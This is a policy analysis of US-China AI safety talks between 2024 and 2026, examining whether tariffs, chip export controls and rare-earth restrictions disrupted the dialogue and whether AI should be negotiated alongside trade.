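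The winter after the truce is more informative, because the trade war had eased and the administration had not changed. When Trump and Xi concluded the truce in South Korea, Xi named AI among several promising areas for cooperation, according to the Chinese account. Yet no official AI talks are known to have taken place in the following six months. If the tariff war had been the only obstacle, a meeting that winter would have been likely. The truce may have needed more time to have an effect, since governments need time to prepare talks and may wait to see whether a truce lasts.

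### From Beijing to New York

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed there to a new round of talks on AI safety but had announced few details by July. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) describes the outcome as a discussion of shared safety standards, with no agreement. Both accounts could be right if the leaders agreed to talk but signed nothing and set no date. The US trade representative said chip export controls did not come up.

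Chinese academics were fairly hopeful. A Fudan University commentary (2026) said the summit had helped to place AI in a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists consulted by Stanford's DigiChina project were less sure what the newly announced channels would deliver.

Neither government explained why so little happened at first, but they were quarrelling over AI itself. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that a memo by Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. According to Asia Times, by July intellectual property protection and the risks of advanced AI were set to top the agenda for the September summit. Chinese state media and commentators also distrusted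 Washington for reasons that did not depend on tariffs. They suspected it wanted AI talks because it feared losing the race, and expected it to tighten controls on Chinese AI development anyway.

New US tariffs that summer did not stop preparations for the talks. Reuters reported the planned dialogue on 21 July, Asia Times notes, and three days later the United States imposed its forced-labour tariffs. Beijing condemned them, but the talks went ahead in September. As with Geneva, this was a mild test of whether trade conflict disrupts talks, since the new tariffs partly replaced the expiring import surcharge.

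When asked on 7 September whether an AI dialogue would take place within weeks, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said only that the two sides were in communication on AI, Phoenix Television reported. The talks took place in New York on 20 September, as part of trade consultations led by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. Bessent proposed a system for warning each other about AI incidents and kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). A day later, Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal.

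On 24 September, China's commerce ministry called the New York session the two countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was their first AI dialogue since the Geneva talks, which diplomats had run separately from trade.

### What the two governments published in September

Trump and Xi disagreed publicly about AI on the first day of their Washington summit. Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi said it must always remain under human control (*'Under human control'*, The Business Times, 2026). The next day, three analysts at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, noted that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). That night the White House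 announced two AI commitments in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Beijing published its own list on 26 September.

Their AI clauses are almost the same. Both announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and an agreement to establish a channel for incidents. The differences are small but some of them matter:

- The American text calls the subject "super intelligence" throughout, and the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which carries the Chinese list, uses "AI" and mentions no agreement about the name.
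- The White House said that the two countries had "established" the dialogue. According to Beijing, they had agreed "on the establishment" of it, which leaves more room for work still to be done.
- The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American text, quoted in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. A meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese.

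AI comes seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list, after cooperation against drugs and before the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. The planned memorandum on military crisis communication appears separately at the end, with no mention of AI. According to IANS, the American fact sheet also reported that the leaders had discussed North Korea and Russia. The Chinese list mentions neither country.

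What both texts omit matters more for AI safety. Neither AI clause defines an incident, sets a deadline for the channel or names the offices that would run it. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to qualify and what each side would have to tell the other. The clauses commit neither side to testing AI models or limiting their development, and they omit any version of Xi's principle of human control. A president opposed to guardrails could accept these clauses because they restrict no American company.

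On 28 September, Beijing also presented the dialogue as useful for more than safety, calling it an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). The joint wording covers both risks and benefits, so each government can emphasise whichever it prefers.

### The missing November session

As of 5 December 2026, there is no known public record of a separate AI session in November. Officials had been vague about it from the start. According to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news service, a reporter asked Mao on 8 October when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, and Mao referred the reporter to the responsible Chinese department.

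Bessent gave the fullest public description of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to discuss ways to keep human judgment in command of AI. This agenda was more ambitious than the September clauses, which did not include testing. But Bessent was describing his hopes, and he still spoke of the incident channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

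IANS had suggested in September that the "next exchange" might mean the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. If so, the governments kept their promise, though two presidents talking briefly about AI could hardly have compared test methods in detail. If they had promised a meeting of specialists, they either missed their deadline or held the meeting without telling the public. An undisclosed meeting is plausible, because governments sometimes keep early technical contacts quiet. Nothing known so far suggests that either side cancelled a session to protest tariffs.

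### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The day after the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would extend the Lima commitment well beyond nuclear weapons.

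The Chinese accounts of the meeting contain no such agreement. In the English version, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. This could cover weapons, but Xinhua presents it as Xi's proposal and does not mention the military. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language account also reports that Trump called for more cooperation in agriculture, energy and "super intelligence", which the English version omits. The Chinese text uses Trump's term only when reporting his words, and uses the ordinary Chinese term for AI when reporting Xi's, so Beijing does not seem to have adopted his term.

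The White House does not appear to have published its own account of Shenzhen, so Bessent's interview is the main American source. He may have presented a general remark by Xi as a military commitment, or Beijing may have left a real commitment out of its summary. His wording was also loose, referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". Taken literally, the first phrase would cover even automatic defences that must react to an incoming missile within seconds, while the second could exclude most battlefield uses of AI. Without a text, neither government could easily hold the other to the agreement.

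The two countries had many economic and technological disputes that week. The United States had just signed a pact on AI supply chains with nine countries. Mao was asked on 16 November whether the pact would affect the summit. According to China News Service, he or she criticised closed and exclusive groups in AI but said that the two sides were still in touch about the meeting. The latest American chip restrictions took effect on the day of the meeting. Bessent described a "robust discussion" of trade but gave no specifics, and the leaders left the tariff cuts and the future of the truce to their December meeting. They could evidently discuss AI without first settling their trade disputes. It is too early to tell whether the 20% tariff that Washington proposed six days later will affect the dialogue.

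### Which explanation fits the timing best

At least four things could explain why official AI talks lapsed and then resumed: the change of American administration, Trump's dislike of guardrails, the jump in AI hacking ability and the trade truce. Comparing periods in which some of these stayed the same helps separate their effects.

| Period | US president | State of trade | Mythos released? | Official AI talks |
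|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Biden | Older tariffs, modest increase | No | Yes |
| February to October 2025 | Trump | Tariff war, with a partial pause from May | No | None known |
| November 2025 to March 2026 | Trump | Truce | No | None known |
| May to November 2026 | Trump | Truce, with some new tariffs | Yes | Yes |

Between the second and third periods, the truce replaced the tariff war but no talks followed, so the truce was not enough on its own, at least not quickly. Between the third and fourth, the president and the truce stayed the same, but Anthropic released Mythos in April 2026 and the two governments agreed to hold talks in May. Chow reports that the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks raised high-level concern about AI in both countries.

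The jump in hacking ability is probably the best single explanation for the timing. It would also explain why an administration opposed to guardrails proposed an incident channel, since warnings offer some protection against hacking without slowing American companies.

There are reasons to doubt it, though. The May summit was the first visit to China by an American president since 2017, and the leaders might have discussed AI even if Mythos had never existed. Beijing was not uniformly alarmed, either. By September it had dismissed as fearmongering a proposal from the AI industry to slow development, according to Stan. Pressure was also growing within the United States. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report on the September agreement, says the agreement came after prominent figures in technology and politics had spent weeks calling for stricter regulation.

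Governments may also want AI talks for reasons that have little to do with safety. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, told an Asia Society event in July that talking to Chinese officials helps Washington learn about China's progress, failures and vulnerabilities. On this view, rivalry is a reason to talk, so holding talks is poor evidence of trust.

The change of administration explains the 2025 gap in talks at least as well as the tariffs do, but it cannot explain why talks resumed under the same president. Trump's reluctance to add guardrails doesn't explain the resumption well either, because he was still reluctant when he agreed to the dialogue in September 2026. It better explains why the two sides promised so little than when they met.

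The truce may still have been necessary. Bessent raised the incident channel at a trade round, and Trump and Xi endorsed it at a summit that both had reason to protect. That summit seems unlikely to have taken place at the tariff levels of April 2025. Trade peace could matter mainly by allowing the leaders to meet, with other concerns affecting whether they then discuss AI.

### Why so few cases cannot settle the matter

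Isolating the effect of trade would require comparing periods that were alike in every important way except their trade relations. The closest available comparison, between the tariff war and the first winter of the truce, suggests no immediate effect. But it covers only the time before Mythos, when the administration had little interest in AI safety talks, so a change in tariffs would not have started or stopped them.

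A severe tariff war at a time when both governments were worried about powerful AI models would be revealing, but it has not yet happened. The table also covers only four periods, while four causes that can each be present or absent can combine in 16 ways. The four periods are not independent either, because the same two leaders made most of the decisions in three of them.

With so few periods, coincidences are also easy to find. Suppose talks occur in two of four periods, and some unrelated factor is also present in exactly two. There are six ways to choose two periods out of four, so the factor has a one-in-six chance of matching the talks perfectly. With four such independent factors, the chance that at least one matches perfectly is 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 52%. Somebody who searched the news for a cause would probably find a factor that matched, even if none had any effect. The truce doesn't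 match perfectly anyway, because talks took place without it in 2024 and did not take place during its first winter.

Public records are also incomplete, because governments announce summits and agreements but seldom announce that they declined a meeting or answered an email late. Tariffs could have made officials slower or less candid without changing the dates of announced meetings. This might matter a good deal for safety, since officials can meet on schedule and still exchange nothing useful.

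The next few months may be a better test of whether trade tensions disrupt the AI talks than the past two years were. If the trade truce lapses on 10 January 2027 and the AI dialogue continues, that would be good evidence that the dialogue can survive a serious trade conflict. If both collapse together, that would strengthen the case that trade tensions disrupt the talks, unless a crisis over Taiwan or a new dispute about chips began in the same weeks.

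## What happens when AI safety is negotiated alongside trade?

The AI dialogue and the trade truce could collapse together partly because the same officials negotiate both. When China's commerce ministry described the New York talks on 24 September 2026, it mentioned the AI session along with tariff cuts, new trade and investment councils and the extension of the truce, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

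Neither government has said that progress in AI talks depends on tariffs, but it is easier to try linking the two when the official asking for a tariff cut also helps schedule the next AI session.

### Who negotiates

Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side in New York, opposite US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) names no one else. Fortune (2025) reported that a vice minister of commerce and a vice minister of finance joined He at the Geneva tariff talks in May 2025. These officials have decades of trade experience, but neither the commerce ministry nor the finance ministry tests AI models. That may not have mattered much in New York, where part of the AI discussion was about how to set up a formal dialogue, according to *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of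 Xi visit* (Mueller, 2026), but it would matter a great deal if the two sides began comparing test methods.

Bessent is in charge of the AI talks because they grew out of the trade negotiations Trump had already given him, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis written before the September meetings. It warns that the Treasury has little history in AI and that his small staff will be stretched. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has most of the government's skill in testing advanced models, which it does under voluntary agreements with the companies. National nuclear laboratories have also secretly tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024. CAISI cannot block a model's release, and its position is shaky, since the White House pushed out CAISI's new head after four days in April 2026.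 Bessent would also need help from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, with whom he has differed over chip restrictions, according to AsiaOne.

On the Chinese side, Vice Premier He Lifeng oversees finance, domestic commerce and trade talks with the United States. Another vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, oversees science and technology policy. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which approves generative AI services for release, comes under a Communist Party commission in which Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi, has a senior role. The foreign ministry has its own AI coordinator, Sun Xiaobo, who spoke for it at a conference in Shanghai in July, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), but no public account places him in New York. Technical specialists from either country may have attended without any announcement. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds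 Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that, as of 17 November, neither government had said who would staff the incident channel.

Security and foreign policy officials, rather than trade officials, led the Geneva AI talks of May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. In the Brookings paper *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) describe the Americans as technical experts and the Chinese team as political, and say this mismatch caused the discussion to drift into politics and trade. Asia Society describes the same American channel as generalist. Chhabra and Center specialised in technology policy, so each description is partly fair. If MacCarthy and Schonander are right, trade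 can take over an AI meeting even when no trade ministry runs it.

### How linkage can make or break a deal

Economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett make the case for linking issues in *An Economic Theory of Mutually Advantageous Issue Linkages in International Negotiations* (1979). Governments often reject deals with large overall benefits because most of those benefits would go to the other side. The side that gains more could pay the other in cash, but governments find this hard to defend at home. Tollison and Willett instead propose pairing the deal with a second one that mostly benefits the side that gains less from the first.

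The payoffs below are invented. Linkage makes a deal possible in the top half of the table and blocks one in the bottom half.

| Proposal | Gain to US | Gain to China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of AI test methods, alone | +3 | −1 | China refuses |
| Tariff cut, alone | −1 | +3 | US refuses |
| Test methods and tariff cut together | +2 | +2 | Both accept |
| Incident channel, alone | +1 | +1 | Both accept |
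| Permanent rare-earth deal, alone | +2 | −3 | China refuses |
| Incident channel and rare-earth deal together | +3 | −2 | China refuses, and the channel is lost |

Negotiators could save the incident channel by agreeing to it separately. But Washington gets 3 from the whole package and only 1 from the channel, so it might hold out for the package in the hope that Beijing gives way. *Negotiation Arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) shows more generally that adding an issue can destroy the room for agreement as well as create it.

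Linking the two negotiations can also cause failure even when both sides want both deals. Suppose an AI agreement has a 90% chance of success on its own and a trade agreement has a 60% chance. If neither can go ahead without the other and their chances are independent, the chance that both succeed is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. Linkage alone has therefore lowered the AI agreement's chance of success from 90% to 54%.

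Linkage may be worth this risk if one country would need a trade concession to accept the AI agreement. An incident channel probably wouldn't require one, because each government gains from receiving warnings. Parallel rules or verified limits might, since one country could have to give up more than the other. The case for linkage is therefore strongest for ambitious agreements, which also require the most trust.

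The political scientist Ernst Haas was warier in *Why Collaborate?* (1980). He distinguished tactical linkage, in which a negotiator ties unrelated subjects together for leverage, from substantive linkage, in which the parties come to believe that the subjects affect each other. A partner in a tactical deal has little reason to keep it once the other side stops providing what it offered in return. A deal linking soybeans to AI testing would be tactical, because neither affects the other.

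The best statistical evidence on linking issues in negotiations is fairly encouraging. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (2012), Paul Poast compared similar negotiations over European military alliances between 1860 and 1945, with and without an offer of trade benefits. He included negotiations that failed, which studies of signed treaties miss. The offers substantially increased the chance of agreement. However, these governments were looking for allies and trade was a reward, so the results provide little evidence about rivals who use tariffs as a threat, or about whether a linked agreement survives a later trade dispute.

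### What happened with fentanyl

Cooperation against fentanyl is the closest precedent for AI safety within US-China relations, because fentanyl is a technical safety problem that Washington has tied to trade during two trade wars.

| Date | American action | Chinese action |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 to May 2019 | Delays a tariff increase | Promises to control all fentanyl variants, and does so from 1 May 2019 |
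| August 2022 | House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | Suspends counternarcotics cooperation |
| November 2023 to September 2024 | Lifts export restrictions on a Chinese police forensic institute | Resumes cooperation and controls three more precursors, the chemicals used to make the drug |
| February to March 2025 | Imposes a 20% fentanyl tariff | Retaliates with tariffs |
| November 2025 | Halves the fentanyl tariff | Requires licences to export 13 chemicals to North America |
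| September 2026 | Welcomes new controls, seven months after losing the tariff in court | Adds export controls on two more precursors |

China kept its 2019 promise to ban fentanyl variants as a class. It had previously banned them one at a time, so chemists could alter the molecule slightly and sell a legal version. Nine days after the new rule took effect, the United States raised tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese goods from 10% to 25%, but China left the rule in place. That August, Trump still complained that Xi had not stopped fentanyl sales.

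Direct shipments of finished fentanyl from China fell sharply, but Chinese suppliers sold precursors to Mexican traffickers, who made the drug themselves. American deaths involving synthetic opioids rose from about 36,000 in 2019 to about 74,000 in 2022. A government can keep its promise while the underlying problem gets worse. An AI agreement that covered only large companies' models could fail in a similar way if dangerous work moved elsewhere.

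In 2025 China made a broader promise, agreeing to "halt the flow" of fentanyl precursors to the United States, according to the White House. That November it issued a licensing rule, which can reduce the flow but doesn't guarantee a halt. Deaths fell to about 48,000 in 2024, before the fentanyl tariff existed, so the tariff cannot have caused that decline.

It is hard to say whether the fentanyl tariff made China cooperate. The licensing rule came on the day the tariff was halved, which looks like an exchange. But Beijing had tightened controls in 2024, after Washington removed the forensic institute from its export blacklist, so a modest concession had worked without any tariff. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports the two additional controls of September 2026 among the summit outcomes, alongside the AI channel and the truce extension. By then the Supreme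 Court had struck down the fentanyl tariff, though Washington could still threaten others.

The dispute over Taiwan has damaged US-China cooperation more visibly than tariffs have. In August 2022 Beijing responded to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan by suspending drug cooperation, climate talks and several military contacts at once, although none of them had anything to do with the visit. In 2025 Beijing warned that tariffs would harm drug cooperation, but it is not known to have formally suspended that cooperation, even when new American tariffs reached 145%. The kind of cooperation also mattered, since in 2022 China stopped the drug meetings but kept its ban on fentanyl variants, which was domestic law. The AI dialogue has so far produced only meetings and a planned communication channel, so it has little of the kind of cooperation that survived in 2022.

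### Whether to keep AI in the trade talks

The best argument for the trade channel is that it already exists and has the leaders' attention. He Lifeng is a longtime associate of Xi, and Trump trusts Bessent with one of his main foreign policy interests. The September session was part of the eighth round of trade consultations since the mechanism began in May 2025. Rounds have taken place about every two months, far more often than official AI talks. The negotiators also speak between rounds, while an AI specialist with a worrying test result might wait months for that kind of access. Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026) describes a July video call of more than an hour between He, Bessent and Greer, mostly to prepare for Xi's visit.

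Negotiating AI safety alongside trade also gives governments more to offer in exchange. After the Geneva tariff deal of May 2025, an opinion article in the South China Morning Post urged Trump and Xi to use the opening to negotiate an AI safety treaty. The treaty would restrict development only once a network of AI safety institutes, including China's, judged that models were close to posing a global threat. It would be enforced through controls on computing power that applied equally to both countries and replaced the one-sided American restrictions. China might well value that change, so the United States could offer it as an inducement to agree. But the treaty would require verified limits, and the two governments have yet to define an AI incident.

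MacCarthy and Schonander, by contrast, argue that the AI dialogue should not be a negotiation. Each government would share its methods for testing models and reducing risks, and would adopt the safeguards it thought useful, whatever the other did. They cite the Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons, for which Biden and Xi negotiated when to announce their positions, but neither made his commitment conditional on the other's. They would exclude chip controls from the dialogue, and they reject offering China better chips in return for limits on its open models, which anyone can download and modify.

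If both governments would take a safety measure anyway, linking it to trade gains nothing and gives each something to withhold. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, goes further, arguing that shared vulnerability makes a warning channel "self-enforcing". That is too optimistic, because sending a warning can embarrass a government or expose its intelligence secrets. MacCarthy and Schonander's approach has a similar weakness, because it offers no way to obtain a safeguard that one country finds burdensome.

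Another fear is that leaders will trade safety away. Trump has called arms sales to Taiwan "a very good negotiating chip" with China, and in September 2026 a White House review was still holding up a package worth more than $14 billion, according to the Heritage Foundation (2026). If arms for Taiwan are open to bargaining, an official could reasonably worry that leaders might give up an AI testing agreement in return for soybean purchases. American security agencies also worry that Beijing will demand computer chips in return for cooperating on safety. Either fear could lead the agencies to withhold technical staff and information from a Treasury-run dialogue.

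Moving AI into a separate channel would bring better-qualified people into the talks, but it would not stop either government from suspending them over other disputes. Climate and counternarcotics officials had their own channels in 2022, and Beijing suspended both. Dividing the work looks more useful than separating AI from trade completely. Trade negotiators and leaders could approve the work, while CAISI and its Chinese counterparts met on their own schedule and officials outside the trade ministries staffed the incident channel around the clock. Asia Society expects a similar arrangement to emerge over one to two years, with expert exchanges under political oversight. Finding counterparts for CAISI may be awkward, because its nearest Chinese equivalent is a network of institutes that does not test models itself, although several of its members do.

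### If the truce lapsed on 10 January 2027

Neither government has said what would happen to the AI dialogue if the truce expired, so any answer is inference. The September commitments on AI do not mention the truce, and nothing in them would end automatically on 10 January. If negotiators missed the date but kept talking, the AI dialogue would most likely be delayed, because He, Bessent and their staffs would spend their time on tariffs.

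A lapse followed by escalation would be more dangerous. The United States could raise its proposed 20% tariff, and China could restore its suspended tariffs and rare-earth controls. Either government could then postpone an AI session to show displeasure, since it would lose little and could reverse the decision within days. Postponement seems more likely than formal cancellation, because China is not known to have formally suspended drug cooperation during the much harsher tariff war of 2025.

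The incident channel would be most at risk while it was unfinished. Neither government had announced by 5 December 2026 that the channel was working, and officials can stall an unfinished channel by not scheduling the next meeting. Once it had staff and agreed procedures, closing it would take a deliberate decision, and the government that closed it would also stop receiving warnings. Even a finished channel might not work in a crisis, since either side could leave a message unanswered.

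## Do chip export controls harm cooperation more than tariffs do?

American export controls on AI chips give Beijing a better reason than tariffs do to distrust American proposals on AI safety, because the controls are meant to hold back Chinese AI. The trade truce leaves most of them in place, so they will keep limiting China's computing power whether or not negotiators extend the truce in January 2027. But the controls have not disrupted official AI talks any more visibly than tariffs have. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on the day a major new chip rule took effect.

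Tariffs affect AI less directly than chip export controls do. In Fortune's *How Trump's tariffs could fuel China's AI push*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a centre-right American think tank, argues that tariffs could weaken the United States in AI by unsettling markets, discouraging investment and pushing allies towards Chinese technology. If he is right, tariffs might help Chinese laboratories.

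### How the controls work

Companies train AI models on thousands of specialised chips, most of which Nvidia designs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control office, scores each chip by its total processing performance. This is how many trillion operations the chip can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

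Exporters need a licence to send China chips that score above a set limit. BIS can judge each application on its merits or start from a presumption of denial, which is close to a ban. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including those the Taiwanese company TSMC makes for Nvidia. Beijing objects to this as "long-arm jurisdiction", but it claimed a similar power in October 2025. Its new rare-earth controls covered products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

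### Tightening and loosening since 2022

The controls have expanded "in fits and starts" since October 2022, according to an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

| Date | US chip policy | Chinese response | Official AI talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts the most powerful AI chips and chipmaking tools | Complains to the World Trade Organization | None yet |
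| October 2023 | Restricts the slower chips Nvidia had designed for China | Requires licences for graphite exports | Biden and Xi agree to hold talks four weeks later |
| December 2024 | Restricts advanced memory chips and blacklists 140 entities | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | None known |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for Nvidia's H20 | Had already restricted rare earths over tariffs | None known |
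| July 2025 | Agrees to allow H20 sales | Discourages companies from buying it | None known |
| January 2026 | Opens the way for the more powerful H200 | Places few orders | None known until May |
| November 2026 | Restricts overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | Threatens countermeasures | Trump and Xi discuss AI the same week |

Chip controls do not appear to determine whether the two governments talk about AI. Biden and Xi agreed to hold AI talks soon after Washington tightened the controls in October 2023, and no talks are known from the months after Trump loosened them by allowing H20 sales. Other causes were at work in both cases, so they don't show that restrictions help, but they are evidence against the idea that Beijing makes looser chip rules a condition for meeting.

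The clearest reversal of an export control involved Nvidia's H20 chip. Nvidia designed the chip to stay within the 2023 limits. It has only about 15% of the H100's processing performance, but its fast memory makes it good at running trained models. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for it, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. Three months later the administration agreed to let sales resume. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of the trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue. Selling an exemption made it harder for Washington to present the control as purely a national security measure.

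By then Beijing was discouraging purchases. At the end of July, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in the H20, hidden ways for an outsider to access or control the chip. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips.

In December 2025 Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, which pairs the H100's processor with more memory. A BIS rule the next month replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applicants who met extra security requirements. By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026) takes these figures from a House committee report and cautions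 that the approved chips were not necessarily sold.

Bessent said in November that there had been "a paucity of orders" for the H200 because China was trying to build its own chips, AsiaOne reports. Another likely reason is that Chinese companies could rent better chips abroad than they could buy at home.

### The rule on overseas data centres

American controls had mainly governed where chips were shipped and had done little to restrict who used them over the internet. A Chinese company could rent time on chips in Malaysia that it was not allowed to import. The rule that BIS issued on 16 November 2026 restricts this by requiring exporters to get a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

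Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for "significant" at a combined score of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their top speed, that many chips would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report to the government. A Chinese company could still rent enough chips to run a modest service, but could not train a leading model unless its supplier obtained a licence. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the work among networked sites, because BIS counts these as one. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after receiving the chips.

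BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The limit on renting is hard to reconcile with the sales BIS has approved. Its H200-class approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, a Chinese technology company. If these were all H200s and Tencent ran them together, it could finish the same 10²⁶ training run in about 20 days. A Chinese official comparing the two policies would struggle to tell how much computing power Washington thinks China can safely have.

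ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that BIS issued the rule on the day Trump left for Asia. The timing probably had more to do with a scandal than with the AI talks. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November amid scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. American officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The company says it takes export control laws very seriously.

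Beijing objected at once, and on 17 November a foreign ministry spokesman called the rule economic coercion, according to *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (蔺, 2026). The commerce ministry said China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way" (*China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, Global Times, 2026). Two days later the rule took effect and Xi met Trump as planned. According to AsiaOne, Beijing's account of the meeting did not mention chip controls.

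This was a harder test for AI diplomacy than the modest tariff increase of May 2024, because the restriction was aimed at Chinese AI and came with only three days' notice. It was still an imperfect test, because Xi was hosting a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders and had good reason to want it to go smoothly. There is also no public record of the separate AI session that the two governments seemed to promise for November. No evidence links its absence to the chip rule, but the timing makes a link possible.

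### Bessent against Lutnick

American chip policy also confuses Beijing because senior officials disagree about it in public. On 13 November Bessent told CNBC that he was "frustrated" with the Commerce Department. He said the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on an export control list, but Commerce "has the pen". *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026) calls this an unusually public rebuke and cites a New York Times report that Lutnick had resisted tighter limits on Nvidia's sales.

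Three days later, the Commerce Department released the data-centre rule, which BIS (2026) described as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own rule. The same day, Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. Commerce and the Justice Department defended their record in a joint statement, pointing out that Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024.

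If Trump explained Lutnick's delay correctly, Beijing would conclude from it that chip controls depend on the state of trade relations and that patience or pressure can soften them. Bessent's position would instead lead Beijing to see the controls as a security measure that will stay. But even Bessent was inconsistent. On 13 November he said Trump did not want China to receive any Nvidia chips "above H100s", but a week later he named the H200 as the most advanced chip China could buy. By then he was also playing down his differences with Lutnick and saying that no further restrictions were needed.

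Bessent also leads the AI talks, which is awkward for cooperation on safety. His Chinese counterparts are supposed to exchange warnings about dangerous AI with him, even though his department helped write the latest limits on China's computing power. If the two sides ever wanted to discuss chips, a promise from him might carry more weight. But anything his counterparts tell him about the weaknesses of Chinese models would go to an official who is also trying to keep American companies ahead.

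### Rare earths as retaliation

China has answered both tariffs and chip controls by restricting mineral exports, its strongest economic weapon. In December 2024, it banned exports of three minerals to the United States the day after a round of US chip controls. In April 2025, it imposed its first rare-earth controls two days after Trump announced his "reciprocal" tariffs. It imposed far broader ones that October, ten days after Washington extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. This record does not suggest that Beijing objects less to tariffs than to chip controls.

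The truce suspended only the October round of China's two rounds of rare-earth controls. That round covers five more rare earths, some processing technology and certain battery and graphite materials, according to Global Rift, and some industrial diamonds, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Exporters still need a licence for each sale of the seven elements that China restricted in April 2025. Two of these, dysprosium and terbium, go into the powerful magnets in electric cars and missiles.

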